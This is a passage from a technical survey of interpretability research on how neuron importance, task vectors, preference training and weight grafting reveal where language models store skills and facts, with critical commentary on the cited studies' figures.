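Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared how the important neurons change in OLMoE and OLMo-7B. They used 906 prompts from 12 relations, including capitals, antonyms and the first letters of words. A neuron's importance is the rise in the log probability of the right answer *w* when one adds the neuron's output to the hidden state *x*:

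$$I = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

At each checkpoint they took the 1% of neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative, and compared this set with the one at the next checkpoint. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top 1% at the last pair of checkpoints (%) | 44.2 | 4.9 |
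| Average correlation between the layers' importance at different checkpoints | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Drop in correct answers without the top 1% of MLP neurons (%) | 35.5 | 96.2 |
| Drop in correct answers without the top ten attention heads (%) | 9.4 | 50.4 |

OLMoE's overlap of 44.2% means that about 61% of its top neurons were also in the top set at the next checkpoint. In OLMo-7B, only about 9% were. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE forms a stable core of important neurons and OLMo never does.

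Routing alone can't account for the difference. A neuron can affect a prompt only if the router picks its expert, so stable routing would make the top sets overlap more. But if the prompts used only an eighth of the experts, chance overlap would rise from 0.5% to about 4%, far below 44.2%.

On the way to that figure, the overlap in OLMoE rose to 27% by step 70,000, fell to 17.1% at step 200,000 and then climbed until the end. Wang and colleagues describe the dip as a phase of refinement, but it may partly reflect the choice of checkpoints, which were closer together early on and 100,000 steps apart by step 200,000.

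They also report that 1% of the neurons received nearly half of all increases in importance in OLMoE, against about a quarter in OLMo, and take this to mean that training kept reinforcing the same core of neurons. But their formula picks the neurons with the largest increases separately at each checkpoint, so although the increases were concentrated, they could have gone to different neurons each time.

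In the last two rows of the table, an answer counts as correct if it is among the ten most likely tokens. OLMo lost nearly all its correct answers without its top neurons, even though the set of top neurons kept changing. Wang and colleagues infer that OLMoE spreads its knowledge more widely. The attention-head test supports this quite well, since ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total but only 1% of OLMo's. The MLP-neuron test is harder to compare between the models, because many of the neurons removed from OLMoE were in experts that a given prompt wouldn't have used.

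The comparison also cannot establish that the experts cause the difference, because OLMoE has half as many layers, was trained on twice as many tokens, and had more code and mathematics in its training text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data. Isolating the effect of the experts would require two models that differ only in whether they have them.

The result for OLMo needn't contradict the steady MLP layers that Hakimi and colleagues found in a model of the same family and size, because they studied whole layers. A layer can contribute to nearly every prediction throughout training while the neurons that matter most for a set of facts change almost completely.

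### Reorganisation inside experts

A study of the same OLMoE run seems at first to contradict the stable core. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked all the neurons in each layer at 34 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 1,200,000. They did the same for seven checkpoints of another mixture model, OpenMoE. Their score for a neuron with activation *a*ᵢ(*t*) at token *t* and value *v*ᵢ is

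$$I_i = \lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2},$$

where *g*(*t*) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, or zero if the router didn't pick it. This is the combined size of everything the neuron adds to the hidden states over a body of text. They computed it for eleven kinds of text, including code, medicine and law.

Rankings at neighbouring checkpoints were similar, with a median correlation of 0.939 in OLMoE and 0.842 in OpenMoE. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average correlation was only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE. If changes at each step were independent of earlier ones, 33 steps with a correlation of 0.939 would reduce OLMoE's correlation to roughly 0.13. The actual correlation was higher, so part of the ranking persisted, though most of it changed.

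The ranking of whole experts changed less between neighbouring checkpoints, with median correlations of 0.990 and 0.916. To check whether neuron rankings changed only because routing did, Zhou and colleagues looked for cases in which at most 5% of the routing shifted but the neuron ranking had a correlation below 0.90. They found 240 in OLMoE, and 209 of these met both conditions again on different text. This is good evidence that neurons can reorganise inside experts while routing stays nearly fixed, though such clear cases made up only a small share of the 5,808 comparisons. The ranking of experts also changed a lot over the whole OLMoE run, with a correlation of 0.433 between the first and last checkpoints.

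The two studies of OLMoE differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a neuron important | Its effect on the probability of the right answer | The size of its output, whatever that output promotes |
| Text | 906 short prompts | Documents of eleven kinds |
| Neurons compared | The top 1% | All neurons in a layer |
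| Main comparison | Neighbouring checkpoints | Neighbouring checkpoints, and first with last |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the interval between the checkpoints being compared. Both studies find considerable continuity from one checkpoint to the next, but small changes can add up to a very different ranking. The correlation of 0.337 is also measured from step 5,000, long before Wang and colleagues think the core had formed. A few thousand neurons could stay important from step 100,000 onwards while the rest of the ranking changed.

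However, their own figures suggest that the core kept changing after that. Only about 13% of the top MLP neurons survived from step 100,000 to step 300,000. This is far more than the 0.4% expected by chance, but it means most of the early core was replaced. "Stable core" fairly describes the later part of the run, when neighbouring checkpoints shared more and more of their top neurons. Comparing the top 1% at step 100,000 directly with the top 1% at the end would show how much of the early core lasted.

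Zhou and colleagues found that early in OLMoE's pretraining, after 20 billion tokens, two samples of the same kind of text already shared many more of their top neurons than samples of different kinds did. This remained true throughout pretraining. The model thus kept separate groups of neurons for, say, code and medicine, while the neurons in each group changed.

Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that ranked highest for code from six fully trained mixture-of-experts models, and all six then failed nearly every programming task. Removing a random 10% didn't lower the score on any task they tested by as much as 16 percentage points. But writing a working program takes much more than recalling facts, so the result doesn't show that facts about programming are stored in those neurons. A neuron can also move up the ranking because the router favours its expert more or because its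 inputs have changed, even if its own key and value haven't.

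## Comparing the weights of fine-tuned models

Few developers publish checkpoints from pretraining, but fine-tuned models are plentiful. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models compatible with T5-base, a small text model, and found 427. Subtracting the weights of the pretrained model from those of a fine-tuned one gives what they call a task vector:

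$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Each *θ* is a list of all the weights in a model. With plain gradient descent, the task vector is the sum of the weight updates made during fine-tuning. It shows which weights training changed and by how much, but not which changes matter for what the model learned. Most studies treat it as a single list, without separating MLP layers from attention layers.

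### Clusters of task vectors

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked whether models that learn similar things end up with similar weights. "Knowledge" in their title means a low loss on a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and has little to do with facts like the location of Paris. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, on 36 English text classification datasets. The tasks include identifying a text's topic or sentiment, and natural language inference (NLI), which is judging whether one sentence follows from another.

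Each task vector had about 120 million entries. The team clustered the vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. Straight-line distance gave no clear clusters, probably because it also depends on how long a model has trained.

They fine-tuned 20 models on each of 12 general datasets, with different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the training texts and the starting weights of the classifier on top of the model. When the algorithm sorted these models into 12 clusters, 98% landed in the cluster of their own dataset. In a second test, it sorted models trained on NLI, topic and sentiment datasets into three clusters, and 90% landed in the cluster of their own task.

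The paper reports 280 models in the first test, although 12 datasets with 20 seeds each make 240. The extra 40 may come from two small datasets, WSC and CoPA, which the team says it dropped because their results were unstable. But sorting 14 equally large groups of models into 12 clusters could give an accuracy of at most 86%. So either the number of models or the number of clusters is wrong, though the finding doesn't depend on which.

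Gueta and colleagues tested whether the amount of training data changes how far or in what direction a model's weights move. They trained models on samples of 200 to 3,000 texts from nine datasets. The models still clustered by dataset, not by sample size, and 200 texts were usually enough to set the direction. The task seems to matter more than the style of the text. When the team added a group of Twitter datasets, which share a source but cover tasks as different as detecting irony and predicting emojis, the clustering algorithm mostly failed to keep that group together.

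These directions exist only relative to a starting point. The team also fine-tuned a second RoBERTa-base, which other researchers had pretrained separately, on the same datasets. The models then clustered by the pretrained model they came from, whatever their fine-tuning data. So there is no fixed place in weight space for sentiment analysis, only a direction in which a particular pretrained model tends to move when it learns the task. (This regularity also raises the possibility of inferring a model's training data from its weights.)

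### Between and beyond the fine-tuned models

Similar directions don't guarantee that the models in between are any good. To test them, Gueta and colleagues mixed the weights *ω* of pairs of models, leaving out their classifiers:

$$\omega_\alpha = \alpha\,\omega_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With *α* = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. The team then froze the mixture, trained a new classifier on top of it and measured the loss on test data. They did the same for every model they compared, because a model trained on sentiment has no classifier for NLI.

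On average, mixtures of two models trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, did at least as well as the originals. The same was true of mixtures of an MNLI model and a model trained on another NLI dataset. Even mixtures of an MNLI model and a sentiment model did at least as well as the originals when tested on the full range of general datasets.

A line between two models covers very little of weight space, so the team also drew random mixtures of whole groups of models and compared them with the original models and with models outside those groups. For each comparison, the table shows how often a model from the first group had a lower loss than one from the second.

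| Group | Outsiders | Originals beat outsiders (%) | Mixtures beat outsiders (%) | Mixtures beat originals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MNLI | Trained on other general datasets | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Trained on any NLI dataset | Trained on other tasks | 75.3 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Trained on any general dataset | Pretrained model with random changes of the same size | 89.8 | 100 | 90 |

The samples were small. The MNLI group had five originals and, by the team's procedure, five mixtures, so 88% corresponds to 22 of 25 comparisons. The team also made all the mixtures from the same five models.

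Mixtures can beat models that gradient descent has already optimised. Suppose the loss is *x*² + *y*², a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0), and two training runs stop at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a loss of 1, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.5. Averaging helps in any such bowl if the runs stop on different sides of it. The experiment suggests that the loss around these models is roughly bowl-shaped.

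When the team extended the line between the two models' weights past either model, the loss soon rose steeply. They concluded that fine-tuning tends to stop near the edge of a small region where the loss is low and fairly flat.

They also moved away from the average of the MNLI models in random directions. At the same distance from the average as the fine-tuned models, the resulting models did just as well, and they got much worse only further out. Much of the difference between two MNLI runs is therefore probably irrelevant to the task, so comparing the two models weight by weight to find where they store their skill would mostly turn up irrelevant differences. Shrinking all the weights towards zero did no harm even at greater distances, and the team could not explain why.

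### The average as a starting point

If the middle of the region is better than its edge, it might also be a better starting point for learning a new task. Gueta and colleagues averaged the models trained on the general datasets, excluding those trained on the target dataset, and fine-tuned the average on the target. They trained only the biases, which are constants that the layers add to their outputs and that most formulas for MLP layers omit. The weight matrices, including those of the MLP layers, did not change.

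The average did better than the pretrained model on nine of 12 datasets, about the same on two and worse on one. The abstract gives an average gain of 3.06 percentage points, but the individual results show an average gain of 4.03, from 61.5% to 65.5% accuracy. The largest gain was 11.19 points, on RTE. RTE and MNLI are both NLI datasets, and the average tested on RTE still included models trained on MNLI. Some of the improvement may therefore come from earlier training on nearly the same task rather than from the position of the average.

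With at most 1,000 training examples, the reported gain rises to 10.66 points. This figure needs more caution because the averaged models' accuracy on all 12 datasets is the same to two decimal places as with the full training data, so one set of results may be a copy of the other. The larger gain comes entirely from worse scores for the pretrained model, which fell to 34% on MNLI, about the same as guessing among three labels.

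All these tests are rather easy to pass because they use a new classifier. An encoder (the model without its classifier) can do well on a task it never learned, as long as its frozen output contains information that a simple classifier can learn to use. The results also come mainly from one small model and from classification tasks. They show that the weights of the whole encoder change in a consistent direction, but they can't show whether the MLP layers are responsible for the improvement.

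### Several basins for one task

A region of low loss, such as the one around the MNLI models, is also called a basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found more than one basin for the same dataset. They used versions of BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in their random seeds. All the models did fairly well on ordinary test sentences, but their results differed on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" uses almost the same words as "The dog was scared by the cat", so a model that relies on shared words will wrongly judge that the second follows from the first.

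The team took the five models that avoided this mistake most often and the five that made it most often, and interpolated between pairs. They measured whether the loss rose along the way with the height of the barrier:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is 0.3. The barriers were small or absent within each group of five but often large between the groups, even on ordinary MNLI sentences. Grouping all the models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair gave two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, sometimes with shortcuts of their own, while those in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of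 words.

Models fine-tuned on a dataset of paraphrased questions also formed clusters, which predicted which models would detect a change in word order. Longer training did not bring the clusters together. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster became more firmly part of it.

This seems to contradict the single MNLI region of Gueta and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Their models started from RoBERTa instead of BERT. They refitted the classifier for every mixture, which could hide a barrier that appears when interpolating between complete models. They also used only five MNLI models, which might all have fallen into the same basin, and reported averages over pairs. The models could also cluster by task even if MNLI had two basins, because two MNLI models can have more in common with each other than with any sentiment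 model and still have a barrier between them.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. It started with models trained on pictures with an added cue, such as a box, that gave away the right label, and fine-tuned them on pictures without the cue. With a large enough learning rate, a barrier appeared between the original and fine-tuned models, and the two responded differently when the cue changed.

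Two models can have the same low loss on MNLI even if one has learned something about sentence structure and the other mostly counts shared words. This difference matters more to the question of stored knowledge than the exact number of basins, because we couldn't distinguish the two models if we defined knowledge as low loss on a task.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Averaging stays among models that training has already found. Ilharco and colleagues went further and treated task vectors as parts that one can add to a model or take away. A new model has the weights

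$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{new}},$$

where *τ*_new is a combination of task vectors and *λ* a scale that they chose on held-out data. With a single task vector and *λ* = 1, the result is the fine-tuned model itself.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they first fine-tuned it on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the pretrained model.

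| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Pretrained minus the task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Pretrained plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0 | Over 10 billion |

The direction of the change matters, since a random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic comments also stopped the toxic outputs, but it destroyed the model's ability to produce ordinary text. Subtraction also worked for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version, it cut average accuracy on eight image tasks, each targeted separately, from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on the control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

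Adding task vectors combines skills in one model. A model with the vectors for two image tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with the vectors for all eight tasks kept 91.2%. For text, the gain was small despite a search through the 427 published models. Adding a task vector from one of them to an already fine-tuned T5-base raised average accuracy on four tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%.

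Task vectors can also form analogies. Suppose there are labelled Amazon reviews, but the Yelp reviews have no labels. One can fine-tune a model to classify the Amazon reviews and train two more models simply to predict the text of each set. The combination

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon sentiment}} + \big(\tau_{\text{Yelp text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon text}}\big)$$

then serves as a task vector for classifying Yelp reviews. (In practice the team scaled the sentiment vector and the two text vectors separately.) T5-base reached 93.0% this way, compared with 92.3% for the model trained only on Amazon and 93.4% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

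Why does addition work so well in a network full of non-linear functions? Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image tasks were usually close to perpendicular, except for similar ones such as two tasks that both involve reading digits. They took this to mean that the vectors interfere little with each other. The form of the gradient shows that this is only part of the answer. Suppose that, in one weight matrix, the first task adds the outer product of an input *x*_A and an output *v*_A, and the second adds that of *x*_B and *v*_B. Treated as long lists of numbers, the two changes have the dot product

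$$(x_A \cdot x_B)\,(v_A \cdot v_B).$$

Two tasks' changes to a weight matrix are perpendicular if their inputs are perpendicular, and in that case the tasks don't interfere in that matrix. But the changes are also perpendicular if only the outputs are. For example, if both tasks have the input (1, 0), and the first writes (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), the changes are perpendicular, but their sum returns (1, 1) for both tasks. Tasks with perpendicular task vectors can therefore still interfere a good deal, and the drop from 98.9% to 91.2% suggests that there is some interference.

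Another explanation, proposed in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), is that hidden states combine roughly as the weights do, so a model with two added task vectors has hidden states close to a sum of those in the two separate models. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) looks for conditions that guarantee that editing with task vectors works in non-linear transformers.

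Later work still treats the gap to separately fine-tuned models as a problem. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) argues that existing ways of combining task vectors have not reached the method's full potential. Researchers have also kept testing on models like those of 2022. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) uses versions of CLIP and T5 up to T5-Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Success on these models is weak evidence that skills would add up cleanly in a large generative model, especially one already fine-tuned in several stages.

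Subtraction also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. GPT-2 Large may still contain the neurons that promote insults but activate them less often, and a count of toxic outputs can't distinguish this from removal.

### What preference training does to toxic neurons

RoBERTa-base has 12 MLP layers with *d* = 768, or about 57 million MLP weights, just under half of the 120 million entries in each task vector. How much they contribute to a cosine similarity depends on how far fine-tuning moved them compared with the other weights. Determining how the MLP weights changed requires looking at the layers separately.

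Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this down to single neurons. They studied GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one not. With *π* for the probability that the model gives a text, *π*_ref for the probability that the original model gave it, and *σ* for the sigmoid function, the loss for a pair is

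$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right).$$

At first the model is identical to the original, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred text *y*₊ becomes more likely and the other text *y*₋ less likely, relative to the original model. The constant *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes.

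To find the neurons involved, the team first trained a linear classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's last hidden states with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the classifier's vector for toxicity. The logit lens converted the values of the best matches into lists of swear words or of insults such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting one of these values from the last hidden state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

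The training pairs for DPO came from GPT-2, which generated a harmless continuation and a toxic one for each of many Wikipedia sentences, with the classifier steering it towards the toxic version. Training on about 6,000 such pairs reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

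A cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows a perpendicular change of up to 14% of a vector's original length. But Lee and colleagues also report that norms differed on average by less than 0.00001, so the vectors that promote swear words were almost certainly still there.

After DPO, the model activated the toxic neurons less strongly. The hidden states that reached these neurons had shifted, mostly in one common direction, which made their dot products with the neurons' keys smaller. The team traced the shift to tiny changes in the values of many neurons in earlier MLP layers. To their surprise, most of these values had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. This happened because most of these earlier neurons had slightly negative activations, which reverse the effect of a change in the values, as in the gradient analysis by Katz and colleagues.

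Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model to bypass its toxic neurons without removing them. The model has more than 98,000 neurons, and as a test they multiplied the keys of seven toxic ones by ten.

| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.30 |

This confirms that the values can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that lower activations of the toxic neurons are the main reason for the improvement. Enlarging the same keys might also have made the original GPT-2 more toxic, which the comparison doesn't test. The shift in the hidden states also reaches every later layer, so it could lower the probability of swear words through many neurons that nobody labelled as toxic. Separating these effects would require holding the seven activations at their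 original levels in the trained model and measuring how much of the toxicity returned.

The result is still a reason to be careful when interpreting weight differences. Someone looking for the effect of DPO in the neurons that promote swear words would find almost no change, because DPO makes thousands of small adjustments upstream of them.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Lee and colleagues guessed that the small, scattered changes came from a penalty, common in this kind of training and based on the KL divergence, that grows as the model's predictions depart from those of the original. In DPO, the comparison with *π*_ref plays this role. Lee and colleagues contrasted their result with an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, who used ordinary fine-tuning without such a penalty and found that models learned "wrappers" in their late layers.

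A year later, a much larger comparison gave evidence against the guess. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes its own answers and the highly rated ones are made more likely. They also counted DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, counting weights as the same if they differed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning on texts the model hadn't written, only 6% to 15% stayed the same.

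The penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed. When the team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and limits on the size of the gradient, and 68.8% without either. It mattered more whether the training text resembled what the model would have written anyway.

| Model | Training | Close to the model's own text? | Weights unchanged (%) |
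|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised, on the model's own selected answers | Yes | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | DPO, after supervised training on similar data | Yes | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on its own answers | Yes | 86.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO, without that preparation | No | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Supervised, on other text | No | 6.8 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little change if it already gives the training text a high probability. This is convincing for plain gradient descent but less so for Adam, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient.

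Another possible explanation is that some of the "unchanged" weights moved by less than the number format can record. All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight from 0.02 by 0.00003, the published file will usually show no change. If supervised fine-tuning used larger learning rates, that could explain part of the contrast with it. Most of the comparisons use published models, which differ in more than the type of training text.

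Even so, the set of changed weights isn't arbitrary. Two DPO runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% expected by chance. The team also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. In the DPO run, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from the original run, and in a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, 90.5% did. Both models scored slightly higher on average than the ones trained without freezing. Training evidently didn't need to change the frozen weights, although this doesn't rule out that changing a different set of weights could have worked too.

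An update that changes few weights can still have a high rank. LoRA can change every entry of a matrix with a low-rank update, whereas reinforcement learning left most entries unchanged but produced updates with over 99% of the highest possible rank. For example, a diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows and columns can have a rank of 1,000 with only 1,000 nonzero entries out of a million.

In the two cases that Mukherjee and colleagues broke down by matrix, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, the share of changed weights was similar in nearly all the attention and MLP matrices. Only the normalisation layers stayed almost untouched. The MLP layers received most of the changes because they hold most of the weights in such models. This training taught preferences and mathematical reasoning, however, and fine-tuning on new facts might distribute the changes differently. Counting changed weights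 also doesn't show which changes affect the model's behaviour. Finding that out requires an experiment that transplants some of the changes and leaves out the rest.

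## Experiments that move or restrict weight changes

To find out which of fine-tuning's weight changes matter, researchers copy some of the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model and check whether it gains the new ability. Others let only chosen weights change during fine-tuning. Either experiment can show that a set of changes is enough to produce a behaviour.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

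Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced the copying method under the name model grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases. For each task they looked for a mask *γ*, which has a 1 for every weight to copy from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for every weight to leave at its pretrained value:

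$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The initial mask selected the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. The team then adjusted the mask with 100 steps of gradient descent so that the grafted model did well on the task. The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

With the larger of two training sets, these few weights restored at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. Copying the weights that had changed most worked much worse for masks this small, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

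The result doesn't quite show that the fine-tuned model relies on these 8,500 weights. Adjusting the mask is itself a kind of training, and with about 85 million weights to choose from, it may find a set that works well alone rather than the set that matters most in the full model. The grafted models also behaved differently from the fine-tuned ones. On the one-sentence tasks, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.5 percentage points after fine-tuning and 2.5 after grafting.

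The optimiser also mattered. Panigrahi and colleagues had used plain gradient descent on batches. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, no small graft performed well unless they penalised the total distance the weights moved. Adam's more even step sizes would explain this. An ability may therefore depend on a few thousand weights after one training run and on far more after another, even if both models score the same.

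### Grafting at chosen token positions

Nief and colleagues applied grafting to facts and made it possible to choose the token positions as well as the weights. They wanted to tell whether a layer recalls a fact or just passes it on, which is hard with methods such as causal tracing that replace a hidden state. A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so replacing it at layer 20 also replaces the results of layers 1 to 19. Grafting instead changes the weights that process the hidden state.

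Write *c* for a component, such as the second matrix of one MLP layer, and *t* for a token position. The weights in use are

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\end{cases}$$

The procedure goes through the prompt one token at a time:

1. Load the fine-tuned weights for the components chosen at this position, and keep the pretrained weights everywhere else.
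2. Run the token through the model.
3. Save the vectors that later positions will read through attention.
4. Restore the pretrained weights and move on to the next token.

If the model uses the fine-tuned weights only at an actor's name, the pretrained layers at the end of the sentence still use the hidden states that those weights produced at the name.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on film casts from three datasets of 1,000 films each. One had invented films with real actors, one had invented films with invented actors, and one had real films with shuffled casts. Five short articles and five briefer texts described each film. In the tests, the models had to name the other actor after prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The table gives the results for invented films with real actors when all components were grafted at the chosen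 positions.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Right name among the five most likely tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 100% in Gemma |
| First actor's name and last token | All or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much lower in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the first actor's name and last token | Almost none, in all four models |

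Nief and colleagues conclude that the models use two pathways. In the "enrichment" pathway, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star to the hidden state at the first actor's name, and pretrained weights can then extract it. In the "recall" pathway, the fine-tuned weights at the last token find the co-star even though pretrained weights processed the name. For about half of the facts in Gemma, the recall pathway alone was enough.

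The name and the last token don't account for everything in every model. With fine-tuned weights at all positions except the last, GPT-2 XL did much better than the other three models, which scored almost nothing. The team suspects that tokens between the name and the last token can also extract the fact, but they didn't follow this up.

They tested whether the last position itself matters, or only the preposition there, by using a question whose answer begins "An actor named". Recall again took place at the last token. The patterns were similar for all three datasets, even the one with shuffled casts, where fine-tuning had to overwrite facts the model might already know. They also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, each reworded five times. The two positions together again restored nearly all of the new knowledge, but each pathway was weaker alone.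 Each pathway alone was also weaker after gentler fine-tuning, which used a tenth of the learning rate and mixed in some general text.

Counting an answer as correct whenever the right token is among the five most likely makes the individual pathways look stronger than they would in ordinary use. In one of Gemma's last-token grafts, the right name began with "Elizabeth". The model gave this token a probability of 4% and "Julie" 50%, but the answer still counted as correct. The pathways were weaker when the team required the right token to rank higher.

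### Late MLP layers and the attention output matrix

Grafting all the weights at a position can't separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention. To do that, Nief and colleagues needed two models that differed in the facts they had learned but not in how well they had learned the task. They used the reversal curse to create them, fine-tuning one model on sentences that always named the actors in the same order, such as Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett, and another on sentences in both orders. Both models learned the names and the form of the sentences, but only the second could be expected to name Cruise when given Hartnett. The team then copied components from the second model into the first at the last token.

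In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the recall came from the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model together with the attention output matrix, *O*. This matrix converts the information attention heads gather from earlier positions into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. It is separate from *D*, the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores. Leaving out *O* when copying the MLP layers lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. The other attention matrices made little difference.

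Copying either the first or the second MLP matrix along with *O* restored some recall, but good recall required both. The team had expected one of the two to matter more. The result agrees with the gradient formulas, in which the same step updates both a neuron's key and its value.

A further experiment combined three models: a pretrained one, a "task" model fine-tuned on the same kinds of sentences about other actors, and a "relation" model fine-tuned on the facts in the test. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the team used *O* and the MLP weights from the relation model and the remaining attention weights from the task model. At the first actor's name, they copied only the task model's attention weights. This combination reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3. The task model's attention weights had never been trained on the tested facts, so they can't have supplied the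 co-stars' names. However, the team normally used fine-tuned embeddings at the grafted positions, and these may have contributed.

These experiments support the view that fine-tuning writes new facts into MLP layers, but they count against the claim that MLP layers alone hold them, because recall also needed *O*, at least in Gemma and Llama 3. The role of *O* is less clear. Nief and colleagues think it triggers the right response in the late MLP layers, in which case *O* might contain something like a cue for the name, while the MLP layers contain the name itself. A graft can't distinguish this from a fact whose content is divided between *O* and the MLP layers.

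The late-layer result also differs from earlier findings about pretrained facts. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL to middle MLP layers at the subject, and Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention damaged recall more than removing MLP outputs did. Part of the difference may come from the models, since GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment pathway of the four models and only a weak recall pathway. The task may also matter, because a model that has already learned how to attend in sentences about film casts may not need to change its attention patterns to learn a new cast. The team did not break down the enrichment pathway by component, so it is still unclear which weights put the co-star into the hidden state at the name.

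### Training only the keys or only the values

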